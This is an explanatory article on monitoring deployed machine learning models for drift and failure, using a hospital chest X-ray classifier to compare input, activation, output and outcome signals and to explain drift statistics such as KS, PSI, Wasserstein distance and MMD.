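# Monitoring inputs, internal activations and outputs together to catch failures of deployed machine learning models

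## What is watched when a machine learning model is in use

A machine learning model is a program whose behavior comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Hospitals use such models to read X-rays, banks use them to spot fraud, and chatbot companies run them for millions of people. Developers test a model before release, but only on the data they have at the time. After release, the patients, the equipment and the surrounding software all change, and the model keeps returning answers in the right format even when they are no longer right. Ordinary software monitoring tracks crashes and response times, so it does not catch these wrong answers. Monitoring a model means recording measurements from it while it is in use, comparing them with measurements from a period when it worked well, and deciding whether the difference calls for action.

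### One X-ray, from the machine to the diagnosis

A hospital might use a chest X-ray classifier, a model that scores each image between 0 and 1 for several findings, such as pneumonia or cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). Suppose a technician X-rays a 70-year-old woman who is short of breath. A signal is any quantity that someone records from a model in use, and the hospital can record four from her case.

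The first thing to monitor is the input, which consists of the image and its header in DICOM, the standard file format for medical images. The header holds details such as the patient's age, the maker of the machine and the direction of the beam. The hospital can record all this before the model runs, without taking up any doctor's time. The records require storage and pose some risk to privacy, since they describe a real patient.

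The image then passes through the model's layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer, using weights fixed in training, to produce a new list of numbers. These intermediate numbers are the model's internal activations, and the activations of one layer form a vector (an ordered list). The model computes them in the same fraction of a second as the score. However, recording them requires access to the inside of the model, and a hospital that bought its classifier as a sealed product may get only the score. Activations also take up a lot of storage, since one layer can produce thousands of numbers per image.

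The output comes last, and here it is a score of 0.83 for cardiomegaly. The hospital has set a threshold of 0.5, and its software flags any image that scores above it. The output is the easiest signal to collect because it is one number per finding and is available immediately.

The flag moves the woman's image up the radiologist's queue, the radiologist orders an ultrasound of the heart, and a week later the scan shows whether the heart is enlarged. That diagnosis is the outcome, the only signal that directly settles whether 0.83 was a good score. The radiologist's written report arrives sooner, perhaps within hours, but it is not an independent check because the radiologist had seen the flag. If another patient gets a score of 0.1 and nobody orders a scan, there may never be a diagnosis to check the score against.

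Outcomes are hard to collect even when they exist. *CheXstray* (2022), an early monitoring system for chest X-ray models, had to work without up-to-date correct answers. The paper describes the usual substitutes, user feedback and periodic expert audits, as difficult to scale in a clinic with limited staff and many models.

### Drift and harm

Monitoring compares sets of cases, because a single score of 0.83 cannot show whether the model is still working well. The reference window is a period of past data for which the model's accuracy is known, for example the first three months of use, when radiologists checked every image. The hospital compares it with the detection window, a recent period such as the last seven days, which moves forward as new images come in.

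Drift is any change between the two windows in a signal's distribution, meaning how often each value occurs. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, a study of 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario, uses the word only for differences between data collected in the same context at different times. Whether a model would work elsewhere is a separate question, which developers typically settle once, before deployment.

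Plenty of drift is harmless. If the technicians start placing a small letter in the corner of every image, the inputs have drifted, but the scores for heart size may be as good as before. A harmful shift raises the model's error, or the damage its errors cause, beyond a stated limit. Someone has to choose that limit, because data alone can't determine it. The hospital might decide, for example, that the classifier should miss no more than one enlarged heart in ten. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a paper on chest radiography, adds task relevance as a step between drift and harm, since a detectable change may not affect the task, and one that does may still be harmless.

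### What can change

In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change while the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. Suppose the hospital fills up and technicians X-ray more patients in bed. Bedside images are normally AP views, in which the beam enters through the chest and leaves through the back. Patients who can stand usually get a PA view, with the beam running the other way. The heart sits farther from the detector in an AP view, so its shadow is larger. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) documents such a case in real data. The mix of views changed markedly from about June 2020, and the model's performance on cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) declined with it. The change in views is a plausible cause of the decline, but much else was changing in hospitals at the time, so the timing alone doesn't establish it.

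Deliberate changes give firmer evidence. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that helps doctors check feeding tubes on radiographs. The researchers switched abruptly to images from another manufacturer's machines, from patients of other ages, or from another department. Performance fell in every case, and the change of manufacturer produced the clearest drift. The paper calls these changes concept drift, but they are covariate shifts, because the mix of images changed while the correct reading of any given image did not.

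A covariate shift can also start with a clerical error. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes simulations by Merkow and colleagues in which side-view images and children's X-rays reached a model not meant for them.

In a *prevalence shift*, the share of each class changes while the inputs within each class look the same, as when pneumonia becomes more common in winter. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of patients who have pneumonia and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. In summer, when 5% of patients have pneumonia, 1,000 images contain 50 cases, of which the classifier misses 5. Of its 140 flags, 45 are right, or about a third. In winter, when 15% of patients have pneumonia, it misses 15 cases per 1,000 images, and 135 of its 220 flags are right, or about three in five. The number of missed patients triples even though the model's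 error rates stay the same. Whether that counts as harmful depends on whether the hospital set a limit on the error rate or on the number of missed patients.

Many authors call this change label shift. The similar term "label drift" is more ambiguous. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) uses it in one place for a change in the model's predictions and in another for a change in the true labels, and either can change without the other.

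*Concept drift* means that the correct answer for a given input changes. For example, radiologists commonly diagnose cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, when the heart is wider than half the chest. If the department lowered that cutoff, some images that used to count as normal would count as cardiomegaly. The images, activations and scores would look the same as before, so a monitor that records only those could not detect the change.

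These changes often happen together. An epidemic can bring more bedside images, more pneumonia and a disease that was unknown when the developers trained the model.

A *serving fault* lies outside the model altogether. It is a change or bug in the software around the model, so that the same input gives a different output. Perhaps an update alters the way the hospital's system shrinks each image before the classifier receives it. The patients and the disease are as before, and so are the model's weights, but the scores move. An engineer can test for this directly by sending a stored image through the system again and comparing the new score with the old one. (For a chatbot, which normally picks its words partly at random, one repeat is not enough.)

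### Alarms, right and wrong

A monitor raises alarms based on these comparisons. It can raise a false alarm when there is no harmful shift, or raise no alarm when there is one, which is called a missed failure. Correct alarms also come after a detection delay, the time between the start of the failure and the alarm.

When there are few cases, it is hard to keep false alarms, missed faults and delay low at the same time. Suppose the hospital sees ten patients a day with enlarged hearts, and the classifier normally flags nine of them but only eight after a fault. A working classifier would still flag eight or fewer on about one day in four by chance, so an alarm set at eight would go off most weeks. Over seven days, the expected counts are 63 without the fault and 56 with it, and a working classifier would seldom flag as few as 56. The longer window gives fewer false alarms but detects a fault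 later, because on the first day after the fault, six of the seven days of data are from before it. Waiting for the ultrasound results adds further delay.

False alarms also add up across checks. If the hospital runs one check a day on each of 14 findings, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, staff will face about 51 false alarms a year and will probably stop reading the alarms.

Researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to summarize how well a model separates two groups. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because only the order of the scores matters, halving every score does not change the AUROC.

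### What organizations monitor today

Two publications from 2026 give a fair idea of current practice. One, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), collects what practitioners find difficult, drawing on three workshops from April and May 2025 and on 87 papers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It focuses on generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images), but Rao, Keller and colleagues consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning too.

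They sort monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operations: does the service stay up across its infrastructure?
- human factors: how do people and the system interact, and is the output good?
- security: is the system open to attack or misuse?
- compliance: does it follow laws, standards and guidelines?
- large-scale impacts: what are its wide effects on people?

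The hospital's worry about its classifier falls under functionality. Rao and colleagues list two gaps in this category. Practitioners lack tools for comparing models systematically, and they lack settled ways to establish a performance baseline and decide how much deviation from it should trigger a review. Drift and falling performance are hard to detect, datasets with reliable correct answers are missing, and long-term tracking is laborious. Two other gaps matter well beyond functionality. Practitioners lack direct visibility into the model, including its components and reasoning, and there is little research on feedback loops in which people and AI systems affect each other's next actions. These findings come from practitioners' accounts, mostly near-verbatim notes from unrecorded workshops, so they are better evidence of what troubles practitioners than of how common each problem is.

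*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) is the better source on what people actually record. It reviews 94 sources, 37 academic and 57 from the "gray" literature of preprints, tool websites and company reports, and includes a monitoring method only if practitioners had built or used it. It lists eleven things that monitors take in. Several are inputs or outputs (feature values, predictions and, for language models, prompts and replies). Others concern outcomes, such as correct labels, human ratings and business activity. The rest include the reference data and system measurements such as response time.

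The list does not include the model's own activations. The nearest entry is embeddings, short vectors that represent an input or an output. A separate network, called an encoder, can produce these, so they can be recorded without access to the monitored model's internals. Even so, comparing embeddings is one of the less common detection methods in the review. The "reasoning traces" on the list are text that a language model writes while working, so they are outputs.

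An earlier review, by Naveed and colleagues in 2025, also found little use of activations. It covered 136 studies, excluding language models, and its long table of performance measures has only one entry based on activations, from a single study. The two reviews share most of their authors, so they are hardly independent. Both also excluded much laboratory work. The earlier one dropped papers that only proposed a new detection method, and the later one dropped methods with no link to real use. Monitoring activations may therefore be rare in practice but common in research.

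Practitioners closely watch changes in inputs and outputs. In the 2026 review, drift in input features and drift in predictions are among the most frequently monitored properties, while only two of the 94 sources monitor concept drift. Naveed and colleagues separate observation from the later stages of detection and analysis, and write that "observation is not itself a judgement". Recorded data can show that a distribution has changed without showing whether the change does any harm, and a stable distribution does not guarantee that the model is still correct. Fifteen sources report missing or late correct answers as a problem, and fifteen report badly set thresholds that tire out the people who receive the alerts. The review also lists "training-serving skew", where the software prepares data differently in use than it did in training, as an open problem.

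There is little evidence that these monitoring methods work. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine report an evaluation in live use. Medicine appears to be no further along. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of monitoring for clinical AI, states that earlier technical proposals typically each handle one aspect of the problem, and that only a few recent reports describe a monitoring system in operation.

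## What each signal can and cannot reveal in principle

Naveed and colleagues found in their reviews that practitioners mostly record inputs and outputs and rarely record activations. A short mathematical argument shows what activations and outputs could add to the inputs, and which failures none of the three can reveal because none includes the correct answer.

### The argument

The argument needs four premises:

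1. The model is fixed. Its weights and the software around it are the same in the reference window and the detection window.
2. The model is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same activations and the same output.
3. The monitor records everything the model works from.
4. The monitor has the exact distributions, as it would with unlimited data.

X denotes an input, h(X) the activations it produces, and f(X) the output. Under the first three premises, activations and outputs are functions of the recorded input.

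The *total variation distance* (TV) measures how much a signal has changed between two windows. For any yes/no question about a single case, we can compare how often the answer is yes in each window. TV is the largest difference over all such questions. If 20% of images had a letter in the corner before and 60% have one now, and nothing else has changed, the distance is 0.4. TV ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap).

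Now take any question about the activations, such as whether the seventeenth number in a layer exceeds 2. The input determines that number, so this is also a question about the input: does the image belong to the set of images that push the seventeenth number above 2? Every question about activations is therefore a question about inputs, and the largest difference among the activation questions can't exceed the largest among the input questions. The same reasoning takes us from activations to outputs. With X for the reference window and X′ for the detection window:

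TV(f(X), f(X′)) ≤ TV(h(X), h(X′)) ≤ TV(X, X′)

This is the *data-processing inequality*. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states it for a family of distance measures and explains that throwing away part of an observation can't increase the difference. The left half of the chain requires that the recorded activations contain everything the later layers use. Many networks have shortcuts that carry values around a layer, so the output can change while that layer's activations stay the same.

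Activations and outputs are computed from the inputs, so they add no information about the inputs. They do filter out changes that the model's computation discards, leaving only those the model reacts to. These aren't quite the same as the changes that do harm. If a classifier receives each patient's age but gives it no weight, a change in ages doesn't affect the activations, even where the correct answer depends on age.

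When concept drift leaves the inputs unchanged, the input distance on the right of the inequality is 0, so the other two distances are also 0 and none of the three signals moves. In the doctoral thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) likewise concludes that finding such a change requires labels, meaning correct answers for the new cases.

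The chain is also useful in reverse. If the recorded inputs are stable but the activations or outputs have changed, then either the system has changed or the model depends on something that nobody recorded. An output monitor alone could not support that conclusion, because a change in the patients can also change the outputs.

The size of a shift in the inputs also limits how much the model's error rate can change, provided the rule for the correct answer stays the same. Under that condition, whether the model is wrong depends only on the input, so the error rate can't change by more than the distribution of inputs does. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proves this bound, but the actual change can be smaller. In the paper's hospital data, a model trained on records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days lost little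 or no accuracy in the following years, while a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 got clearly worse as the share of patients of other ages grew.

### Four changes to a toy classifier

Suppose a classifier receives three yes/no facts about each chest X-ray. The first, x1, is 1 if the heart is wider than half the chest. The second, x2, is 1 if there is a small letter in the corner, and the third, x3, is 1 if a technician took the image at the bedside. The three are independent, with x1 equal to 1 in 70% of images, x2 in 20% and x3 in 30%. (No hospital has rates like these, but they keep the arithmetic short.)

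The correct diagnosis is Y = x1. The model has learned a slightly wrong rule and flags an image if x1 or x3 is 1. It copies x1 and x3 into two activations, adds them, and flags the image if the sum is at least 1. It is wrong only on narrow hearts at the bedside, which make up 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of images. It flags 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 79% of images, all except narrow hearts in standing patients.

**(a) An ignored feature moves.** The technicians start adding the letter more often, and x2 rises from 20% to 60%. The inputs have moved by 0.4, but the model never uses x2, so the activations don't change, the flags stay at 79% and the error stays at 9%. An input monitor would raise a false alarm. Mougan Navarro simulated a similar case with 50,000 samples, shifting a feature that had no bearing on the correct answer. A statistical test detected a difference between the old and new inputs but detected no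 difference between the predictions.

**(b) Two features swap.** Now 30% of hearts are wide and 70% of images come from the bedside. The model flags 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 79% of images, as before, but it is wrong on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all images. The inputs have again moved by 0.4, the same distance as for the harmless letter, so the size of the input drift does not indicate the harm here. The error rate rises by 40 points, the most that the bound allows.

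The two activations also move by 0.4, so a monitor that records them would detect the swap. A monitor that records only their sum would not, because the sum is 0 in 21% of images, 1 in 58% and 2 in 21%, both before and after the swap. Detection can therefore depend on where in the network the monitor records.

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the same structure. A model adds two numbers, one between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. When the two ranges swap, the distribution of predictions stays the same. The paper monitors *attributions*, which divide each prediction among the input features by how much each contributed, and these do change. Like activations, attributions depend on both the input and the model.

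**(c) The correct answer changes.** Bedside images make the heart look larger than it is, so the radiologists decide to stop diagnosing enlargement from them. The correct answer becomes "x1 and not x3". The inputs, activations and outputs do not change, and the model still flags 79% of images. It flags every bedside image, and all of those flags are now wrong, so its error is 30%.

**(d) The software fails.** An update breaks the step that passes on the heart's width, so the model receives 0 for x1 on every image, while the hospital's log still stores the true value. The model now flags only bedside images, and flags fall from 79% to 30%. It misses every wide heart in a standing patient (49% of images) and still wrongly flags narrow hearts at the bedside (9%), for a total error of 58%. The logged inputs have not moved, but the activations have moved by 0.7 and the outputs by 0.49. No fixed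 model could produce that pattern from the logged inputs, so an engineer can check the software before looking for a change in the patients.

### Where the premises fail

A chatbot's random choice of words violates the second premise, but the inequality still holds. *A numbers-on-foreheads game* (2015) proves it for functions that also use a random quantity, as long as that quantity is independent of the inputs and is the same in both comparisons. However, random sampling makes differences in the outputs smaller. If the toy model reversed its answer at random on 10% of images, the software fault would lower the share of flags from 73.2% to 34%, a drop of 39 points instead of 49. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) defines a *contraction coefficient*, the largest fraction of a difference that can remain after such a noisy step. Here it is 0.8. Changing how much randomness the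 chatbot uses counts as a change to the system, and it can change the outputs even when the inputs stay the same.

When a model retrieves documents, separate logs of questions and documents can miss a change in how the two are paired. Suppose half of a chatbot's users write in English and half in French, and its search tool returns English and French documents equally often, regardless of the user's language. The languages match half the time. Then an engineer fixes the search tool so that they always match. Each log still shows half English and half French, but the answers are very different. A joint record of each question with its document would show the change, so the "input" has to include everything that reaches the model, not just what the user typed.

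Memory causes the same difficulty. A chatbot that remembers earlier messages can answer the same mix of messages differently in different conversations. Treating the whole conversation as one input restores the third premise, but makes the inputs much longer and harder to compare.

It also matters where the hospital logs the input. If it records x1 after the broken step in the software fault example, the log shows x1 falling from 70% to 0, and that fall fully explains the changes in the activations and outputs. The fault therefore looks like a change in the patients. If wide hearts really had disappeared, the model would flag 30% of images, all wrongly, so its error would be 30%. With the fault, its error is 58%, yet the three recorded signals are identical in both cases. The hospital could tell the two cases apart by logging the input twice, once on arrival and once just before the model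 receives it.

The fourth premise, unlimited data, is false for every real monitor. Two batches of X-rays almost never share an image, so comparing the raw images directly would give a distance of 1 every week. A monitor therefore has to compare summaries, which can omit the change that matters.

Mougan and colleagues demonstrate this with two features that are independent in the reference data but have a correlation of 0.2 in the new data, while each feature's own distribution stays the same. The model had learned to predict the product of the two features. With 50,000 samples from each window, testing one feature at a time detected no shift (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), while the same test on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. This is consistent with the inequality because the joint distribution of the inputs did change, and the per-feature tests ignore correlation.

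Outputs can have the same advantage. Mougan Navarro varied the correlation between two features and measured how closely each monitor's reading followed it, with 1 as perfect agreement. Per-feature tests on the inputs scored 0.01, and a classifier that tried to tell old inputs from new ones scored 0.18. Three monitors that used only the predictions scored 0.70 to 0.97, and the attributions scored 0.99. The data were synthetic, and the correct answer again contained the product of the two features, which makes the predictions unusually sensitive to their correlation. The result shows that monitoring a small signal can work better than running a poor test on a large one, but not how often this happens in practice.

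A change of a given size is also easier to detect in a signal with fewer features. Suppose a hospital records 1,000 yes/no fields per image. A change lowers the share of "yes" values in one field from 79% to 70%, and the share of images flagged falls by the same amount. In windows of 200 images, chance alone would produce a change this large about 2 times in 1,000. A monitor that tests only the flags, with a 1% false-alarm rate, would normally catch it. To keep the same false-alarm rate across all 1,000 fields, the hospital would need a threshold of about 1 in 100,000 for each field, and the monitor would typically miss the change.

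### Why accuracy needs labels or an assumption

The difficulty in case (c) is a general one. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can, in general, work out the error rate from unlabelled data, even with perfect knowledge of the reference data, including its labels, and of the new inputs. If the classifier can be any classifier, its accuracy on the new data can be determined only if the known facts and the assumptions together leave one possible relation between inputs and correct answers. Finding the accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible predictor.

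They also show that it is not enough to know that the change is one of two common kinds. For example, suppose the classifier in the previous section's winter pneumonia example flags exactly the images that show a hazy patch. In summer, 140 of every 1,000 images are hazy. Of these 140 patients, 45 have pneumonia, as do 5 of the other 860. In winter, 220 of every 1,000 images are hazy.

If pneumonia has become more common (a prevalence shift), the model makes 85 wrong flags and misses 15 cases per 1,000 images, or 100 errors in total. If instead doctors are sending more patients with hazy lungs for X-rays, and a hazy image means pneumonia as often as it did in summer (a covariate shift), the model makes about 149 wrong flags and misses 5 cases, or 154 errors. The images and flags are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only them will give the same error estimate for both, which must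 be wrong for at least one of them.

If the hospital can justify one of the two assumptions, it can reweight the summer cases to match the winter images and calculate the error. The covariate-shift version also requires that the new images be of kinds that already occurred in the reference window. It would not work for a new disease, because there are no old cases to reweight. Garg and colleagues propose an estimator based on the model's confidence, and acknowledge that it too must fail under some shifts.

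Later work is subject to the same limit. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies models that return a set of possible answers with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. Labelled old data and unlabelled new inputs do not restrict how correct answers now depend on inputs, so the paper finds no such guarantee for each class without further assumptions. Those data alone also cannot establish how closely the added assumptions hold. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), most research on estimating performance has made strong assumptions about where a change comes from. The paper deals with population changes and data faults that occur together, which is the confusion that late logging produced in the toy classifier.

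A method can miss harmful shifts even when its assumptions hold. Nguyen and colleagues' guarantees assume that the rule for correct answers hasn't changed. Their method compares the deployed model with alternatives that do about as well on the old data, and raises an alarm if these disagree with it unusually often on new inputs. If the deployed model is poorly trained, the alternatives may already disagree with it at least as often on the old inputs. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the chance of catching a harmful shift then stays on the order of the false-alarm rate, however many new inputs arrive.

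The impossibility result does not apply once outcomes are available, because they supply the missing labels, but those labels can be wrong. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) includes a case in which the inputs stay the same and random errors enter the labels. If 20% of the toy hospital's recorded diagnoses became wrong at random, the measured error would rise from 9% to about 25%, although the model would still give the same answers for the same patients.

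The table below shows which signals change in each kind of failure, assuming enough data to detect the change. A real failure can combine several of these kinds.

| What has changed | Recorded inputs | Activations | Outputs | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift in a feature the model ignores, as in (a) | Move | Stable | Stable | Error stable, unless the correct answer depends on that feature |
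| Covariate shift in features the model uses, as in (b) | Move | Move, though a later layer may not | May move or cancel out | Error may rise, fall or stay the same |
| Prevalence shift, where the classes look different | Move | Usually move | Usually move | Share of each class moves; error may change |
| Concept drift with unchanged inputs, as in (c) | Stable | Stable | Stable | Error usually changes |
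| Serving fault after the input log, as in (d) | Stable | Usually move; stable if the fault comes after the recorded layer | Usually move | Error usually rises |
| Serving fault before the input log | Move | Usually move | Usually move | Error usually rises |
| Change in memory or retrieved documents that the log leaves out | Stable | Usually move | Usually move | Error may change |
| Random mistakes in the recorded outcomes | Stable | Stable | Stable | Measured error rises, but the model is no worse |

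## Watching the inputs

An input monitor compares summaries of the inputs from two windows. Its designer has to choose a reference window, the features to summarize, a way to measure the difference, and a threshold for the alarm.

### Measuring a change in one feature

The reference window should cover the full range of normal conditions. If it covers only the summer, every winter will look like drift. A hospital that instead compared each week with the week before would miss slow changes. If the average age of its patients rose by a month every week, no single week would look unusual.

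*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) notes that, for aerial and satellite images, a longer detection window also adds processing time to the wait for cases to accumulate.

For a chest X-ray classifier, useful features include the patient's age, beam direction, machine manufacturer and average image brightness. Suppose the reference window holds 500 patients, of whom 20% are under 40, 40% are between 40 and 64, and 40% are 65 or older. In a detection window of another 500, the shares are 10%, 40% and 50%.

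The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic* is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. F(x) is the share of patients aged x or younger:

D = max over x of |F_ref(x) − F_det(x)|

The share of patients under 40 fell from 20% to 10%, and the share under 65 fell from 60% to 50%, so D is at least 0.10.

The *chi-square statistic* works on categories. It compares the count in each category with the count we would expect if both windows had the same shares:

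χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The two windows contain 150 patients under 40 in total, so we would expect 75 in each if the age mix had not changed, but the counts are 100 and 50. For each age group in each window, we square the difference between the actual and expected counts and divide by the expected count. These values add up to 22.2. If only chance were at work, the total would exceed 6.0 only 5% of the time.

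Industry often uses the *population stability index* (PSI), where r and d are a category's shares in the reference and detection windows:

PSI = Σ (d − r) × ln(d / r)

The population stability index (PSI) gives more weight to a change that is large relative to the category's size. In the example, the PSI is 0.09. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, and 0.25 or more calls for action. Ba (2026) points out in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that these limits have no statistical basis, because the effect of chance on the PSI depends on the number of cases and categories. Building on work by Yurdakul and Naranjo, Ba multiplies the PSI by nm/(n + m), where n and m are the numbers of cases in the two windows, and compares the result with the chi-square distribution. In the example this gives 22.9, again far above 6.0.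 The change in ages is small by the rule of thumb, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The *Wasserstein distance* measures how far the values have moved. Q(u) is the age below which a fraction u of the patients fall:

W₁ = ∫₀¹ |Q_ref(u) − Q_det(u)| du

With windows of equal size, this means lining up both groups from youngest to oldest, pairing them off, and averaging the age gaps. If every patient is five years older, the distance is five years. The Wasserstein distance is sensitive to rare but extreme errors. If the average age is 65 and the software records 1% of patients as 999 years old, it rises to about nine years, while the KS statistic rises to only 0.01.

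### Why a p-value is a poor alarm

A *two-sample test* turns a statistic into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both windows came from the same distribution. Many monitors raise an alarm when the p-value falls below 5%. For the KS statistic, that happens when D exceeds about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)).

The limit is 0.086 with 500 cases in each window and 0.0086 with 50,000. A busy site would therefore get an alarm if the share of patients under 65 fell from 60% to 59%, a change that hardly matters. A small site would get no alarm if the share fell from 60% to 52% and that was the largest gap. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) describes the same effect in network-traffic data, where the KS test often flagged more features once a dataset had more than about a thousand samples. The benchmark used a normalized Wasserstein distance with a 5% threshold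 for monitoring without labels.

A fixed limit on the size of a change has the opposite problem. It raises false alarms on small windows, which vary a lot by chance. With ten equally filled bins and a very large reference window, Ba's formula gives an average PSI of 0.18 for 50 new cases even if nothing has changed. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data without any drift, using a PSI threshold of 0.2. With 50 cases a day, the alarm went off on all 30 days. With 200 cases it went off 1.6 times on average, and with 300 it never did.

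Singh's figures should be read with caution. The formula doesn't fully explain why there were still alarms on 29 days with 100 cases a day. The KS test produced fewer than one alarm in 30 days at the 5% level, where even a single test should average 1.5. Singh also writes that a stricter threshold for multiple tests reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables list the same counts with and without it.

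The PSI is also undefined when a category has no cases in one window. *Harbormaster* (2026), a system for detecting unusual ship movements, replaces each zero proportion with 0.000001. With that replacement, a category that falls from 10% of cases to none adds 1.15 to the PSI, more than four times the usual limit for action. For small categories, Ba recommends the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which compares each window with the average of the two and so avoids dividing by zero when a category is empty in one of them.

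*Harbormaster* also combines the size of a change with its significance. It reports drift if the PSI is at least 0.25, or if the PSI is at least 0.1 and the KS p-value is below 5%. The second condition deals with the busy site's problem. The first doesn't check whether the change could be due to chance. With ten bins and 50 cases in each window, chance alone would produce an average PSI of about 0.36, which is above the 0.25 threshold.

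A hospital could instead set the threshold from its own records. It would calculate the distance for each of 100 past weeks without known faults and choose a threshold that only one or two of them exceeded. This also accounts for patients arriving in clusters, such as during a flu outbreak, whereas the standard formulas assume independent cases.

### Changes in how features combine

Suppose half of the hospital's machines store bone as light pixels and half as dark pixels. A field in the image header records which, and the software uses it to invert the dark-bone images before the classifier receives them. If an update reverses the field's values, the classifier will receive every image as a negative.

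Half of the images still have light bone, and half of the headers still specify light bone, so no test on either feature alone can detect the fault, however many images the hospital collects. But the correlation between pixel type and header value has gone from +1 to −1. A chi-square test on their four combinations would detect the fault at once.

Checking every combination quickly becomes impossible, since ten features with ten bins each have ten billion combinations. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) avoids bins. It starts from a measure of similarity between two cases x and y, each a list of features:

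k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity is 1 for identical cases and falls toward 0 as they get farther apart, at a rate set by σ. The squared MMD is then:

MMD² = average k within the reference window + average k within the detection window − 2 × average k across the windows

If the windows have the same distribution, cases are as similar across windows as within them, and MMD² is close to 0. In the reversed-field example, with both features coded as 0 or 1 and σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.68 within each window and 0.61 across them, so MMD² is about 0.155.

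*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* uses a *permutation test* to judge whether such a value could be due to chance. The researchers pooled 200 reference images with 200 new ones and split them at random into two groups of 200. They did this 999 times and counted how often the random groups differed at least as much as the real ones. If that never happens, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

The MMD depends heavily on σ. If σ is too large, all cases look alike, and if it is too small, each case resembles only itself. In Singh's simulations, the MMD with default settings almost never detected a shift in age, even one of 20 years. The MMD is also slow to compute, because two windows of 50,000 cases contain about five billion pairs, and a permutation test adds more computation. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) divides the data into small batches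 and measures how far the reference batches and the detection batches lie from batches of training data. A t-test then checks whether the two sets of distances differ on average. In the paper's simulations, this method detected drift better than the slower methods could in the same computing time.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and test it on cases it did not train on. An AUROC near 0.5 means it can't tell them apart, while a high value means the windows differ. The classifier can use many features at once, and its weights often show which ones have changed. However, it can find only the kinds of difference it can represent. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, would score 0.5 on the reversed header field, while a small decision tree would score 1.

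Singh's logistic regression, with an alarm threshold of 0.6, detected the drift on at most 46% of days, compared with up to 90% for the KS test. But Singh changed only one feature, age, which favors tests that are run on one feature at a time.

### Encoders for images and text

Average brightness captures little of what matters in an X-ray. Monitors for images and text therefore often use an *outside encoder* (a network other than the monitored model) to turn each input into a short vector, called an embedding, and then apply the MMD or a classifier to the embeddings.

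One kind is an *autoencoder*. Its first half compresses an image into, say, 64 numbers, and its second half tries to rebuild the image from them. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. The hospital can monitor either the 64 numbers or this difference, which tends to rise when images no longer resemble the training images. The other common choice is a *foundation model*, a large network trained on broad data for many uses, which can produce vectors without training at the hospital.

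The encoder has to stay fixed. If its supplier updates it, the same X-ray gets a different vector, and every new image appears to have drifted. Retraining an autoencoder on recent images can hide drift, because it learns to rebuild the new images well and the error falls back to normal. A hospital can check for changes to the encoder by encoding the same 100 stored images every week. If it replaces the encoder, it must re-encode the whole reference window.

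Even a fixed encoder discards information. An encoder trained on everyday photographs may keep the outline of the chest but lose the tip of a feeding tube, so a monitor based on it would miss any change confined to the tip.

Text inputs can be compared using categories instead of vectors. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) sorts the requests to a language-model service into categories along several dimensions. It then compares the requests with the data used to evaluate the service, using the Jensen-Shannon distance because it is highly sensitive to categories that appear in only one of the two datasets. The overall score gives less weight to dimensions that largely repeat one another, so that one change does not count several times.

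### How often input drift is harmless

An alarm on the inputs can have very different causes, and the drift statistic alone is not enough to distinguish them. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. Visits from younger users suddenly drop. The shop may have run an advertising campaign aimed at older people, which is harmless. A competitor's sale may have changed how young customers behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a change in the data format may have corrupted the visit counts.

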